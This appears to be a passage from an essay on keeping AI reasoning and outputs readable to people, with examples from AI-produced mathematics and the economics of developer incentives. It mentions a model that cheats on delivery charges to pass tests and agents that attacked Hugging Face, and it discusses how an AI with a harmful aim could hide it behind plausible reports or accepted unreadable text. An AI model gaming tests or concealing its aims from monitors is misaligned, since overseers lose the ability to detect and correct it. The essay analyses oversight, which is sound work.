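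Readable outputs are a safeguard only if someone reads them in time. Very few of the transcripts that Anthropic's automated monitors flag reach a person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote much that people could follow, but METR's investigators studied it after the attack.

The model that cheats on delivery charges has no aim beyond passing the tests. An AI with a harmful long-term aim would have a reason to hide it, and a plausible report in good English might hide it better than a private code, because unreadable messages attract attention. Unreadable text would be more useful to such an AI where people already expected it and had stopped asking what it meant. An AI could therefore have a harmful aim and still produce recognisable outputs, but general acceptance of unreadable work would make such an aim harder to discover.

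### Who would pay for readable outputs?

Customers never see most of an AI's intermediate work, so its readability depends on choices that developers make for reasons other than customer demand. Developers can train a model on human text first, penalise it for moving away from that text, or reward it for staying in one language, which only slightly reduced the performance of DeepSeek's model.

Making work checkable by machine also seems to add fairly little time, at least in mathematics. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and formalising and verifying the solution took another 17, roughly a fifth more. Explaining a result to people may take more human effort. The Free Press Journal mentions one October manuscript, on the Riemann zeta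 function, that people edited to make it more readable.

Reading the papers takes longer than producing them. OpenAI says the average result needed computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a referee needed 40 hours for each manuscript, all 722 would take nearly 29,000 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work. A clearer paper saves time for its readers but not for the developer that pays for the extra clarity, so the developer has little reason to pay unless readers can turn the work down.

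Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom pairs human-readable proofs with formal proofs in Lean so that it can publish in conventional journals, which can reject work. The mathematician Ken Ono, speaking for the company, says this combination sets its work apart from OpenAI's. OpenAI put its manuscripts on GitHub, where they didn't need an editor's approval. Competition can therefore favour readability when human readers judge success.

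OpenAI has since promised to improve the citations, explanations and presentation in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. But Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians don't feel AI companies are keeping their promises to be more transparent. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which is central to particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This avoids other people reading a wrong proof, but nobody else can check the claim until it is released.

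All these promises are about papers for mathematicians. No editor or referee checks a model's private reasoning or most messages between agents. Developers have some selfish reasons to keep them readable, because engineers who can follow a model's reasoning will find tricks like the delivery charges sooner, and a model that cheats is hard to sell. But a company considers mainly its own losses. If switching to latent reasoning, which doesn't use words, made its model noticeably better, the company would keep the extra sales while everyone shared the extra risk. A company that refused to switch would lose customers to its rivals and reduce the overall risk only slightly, unless the rivals refused too.
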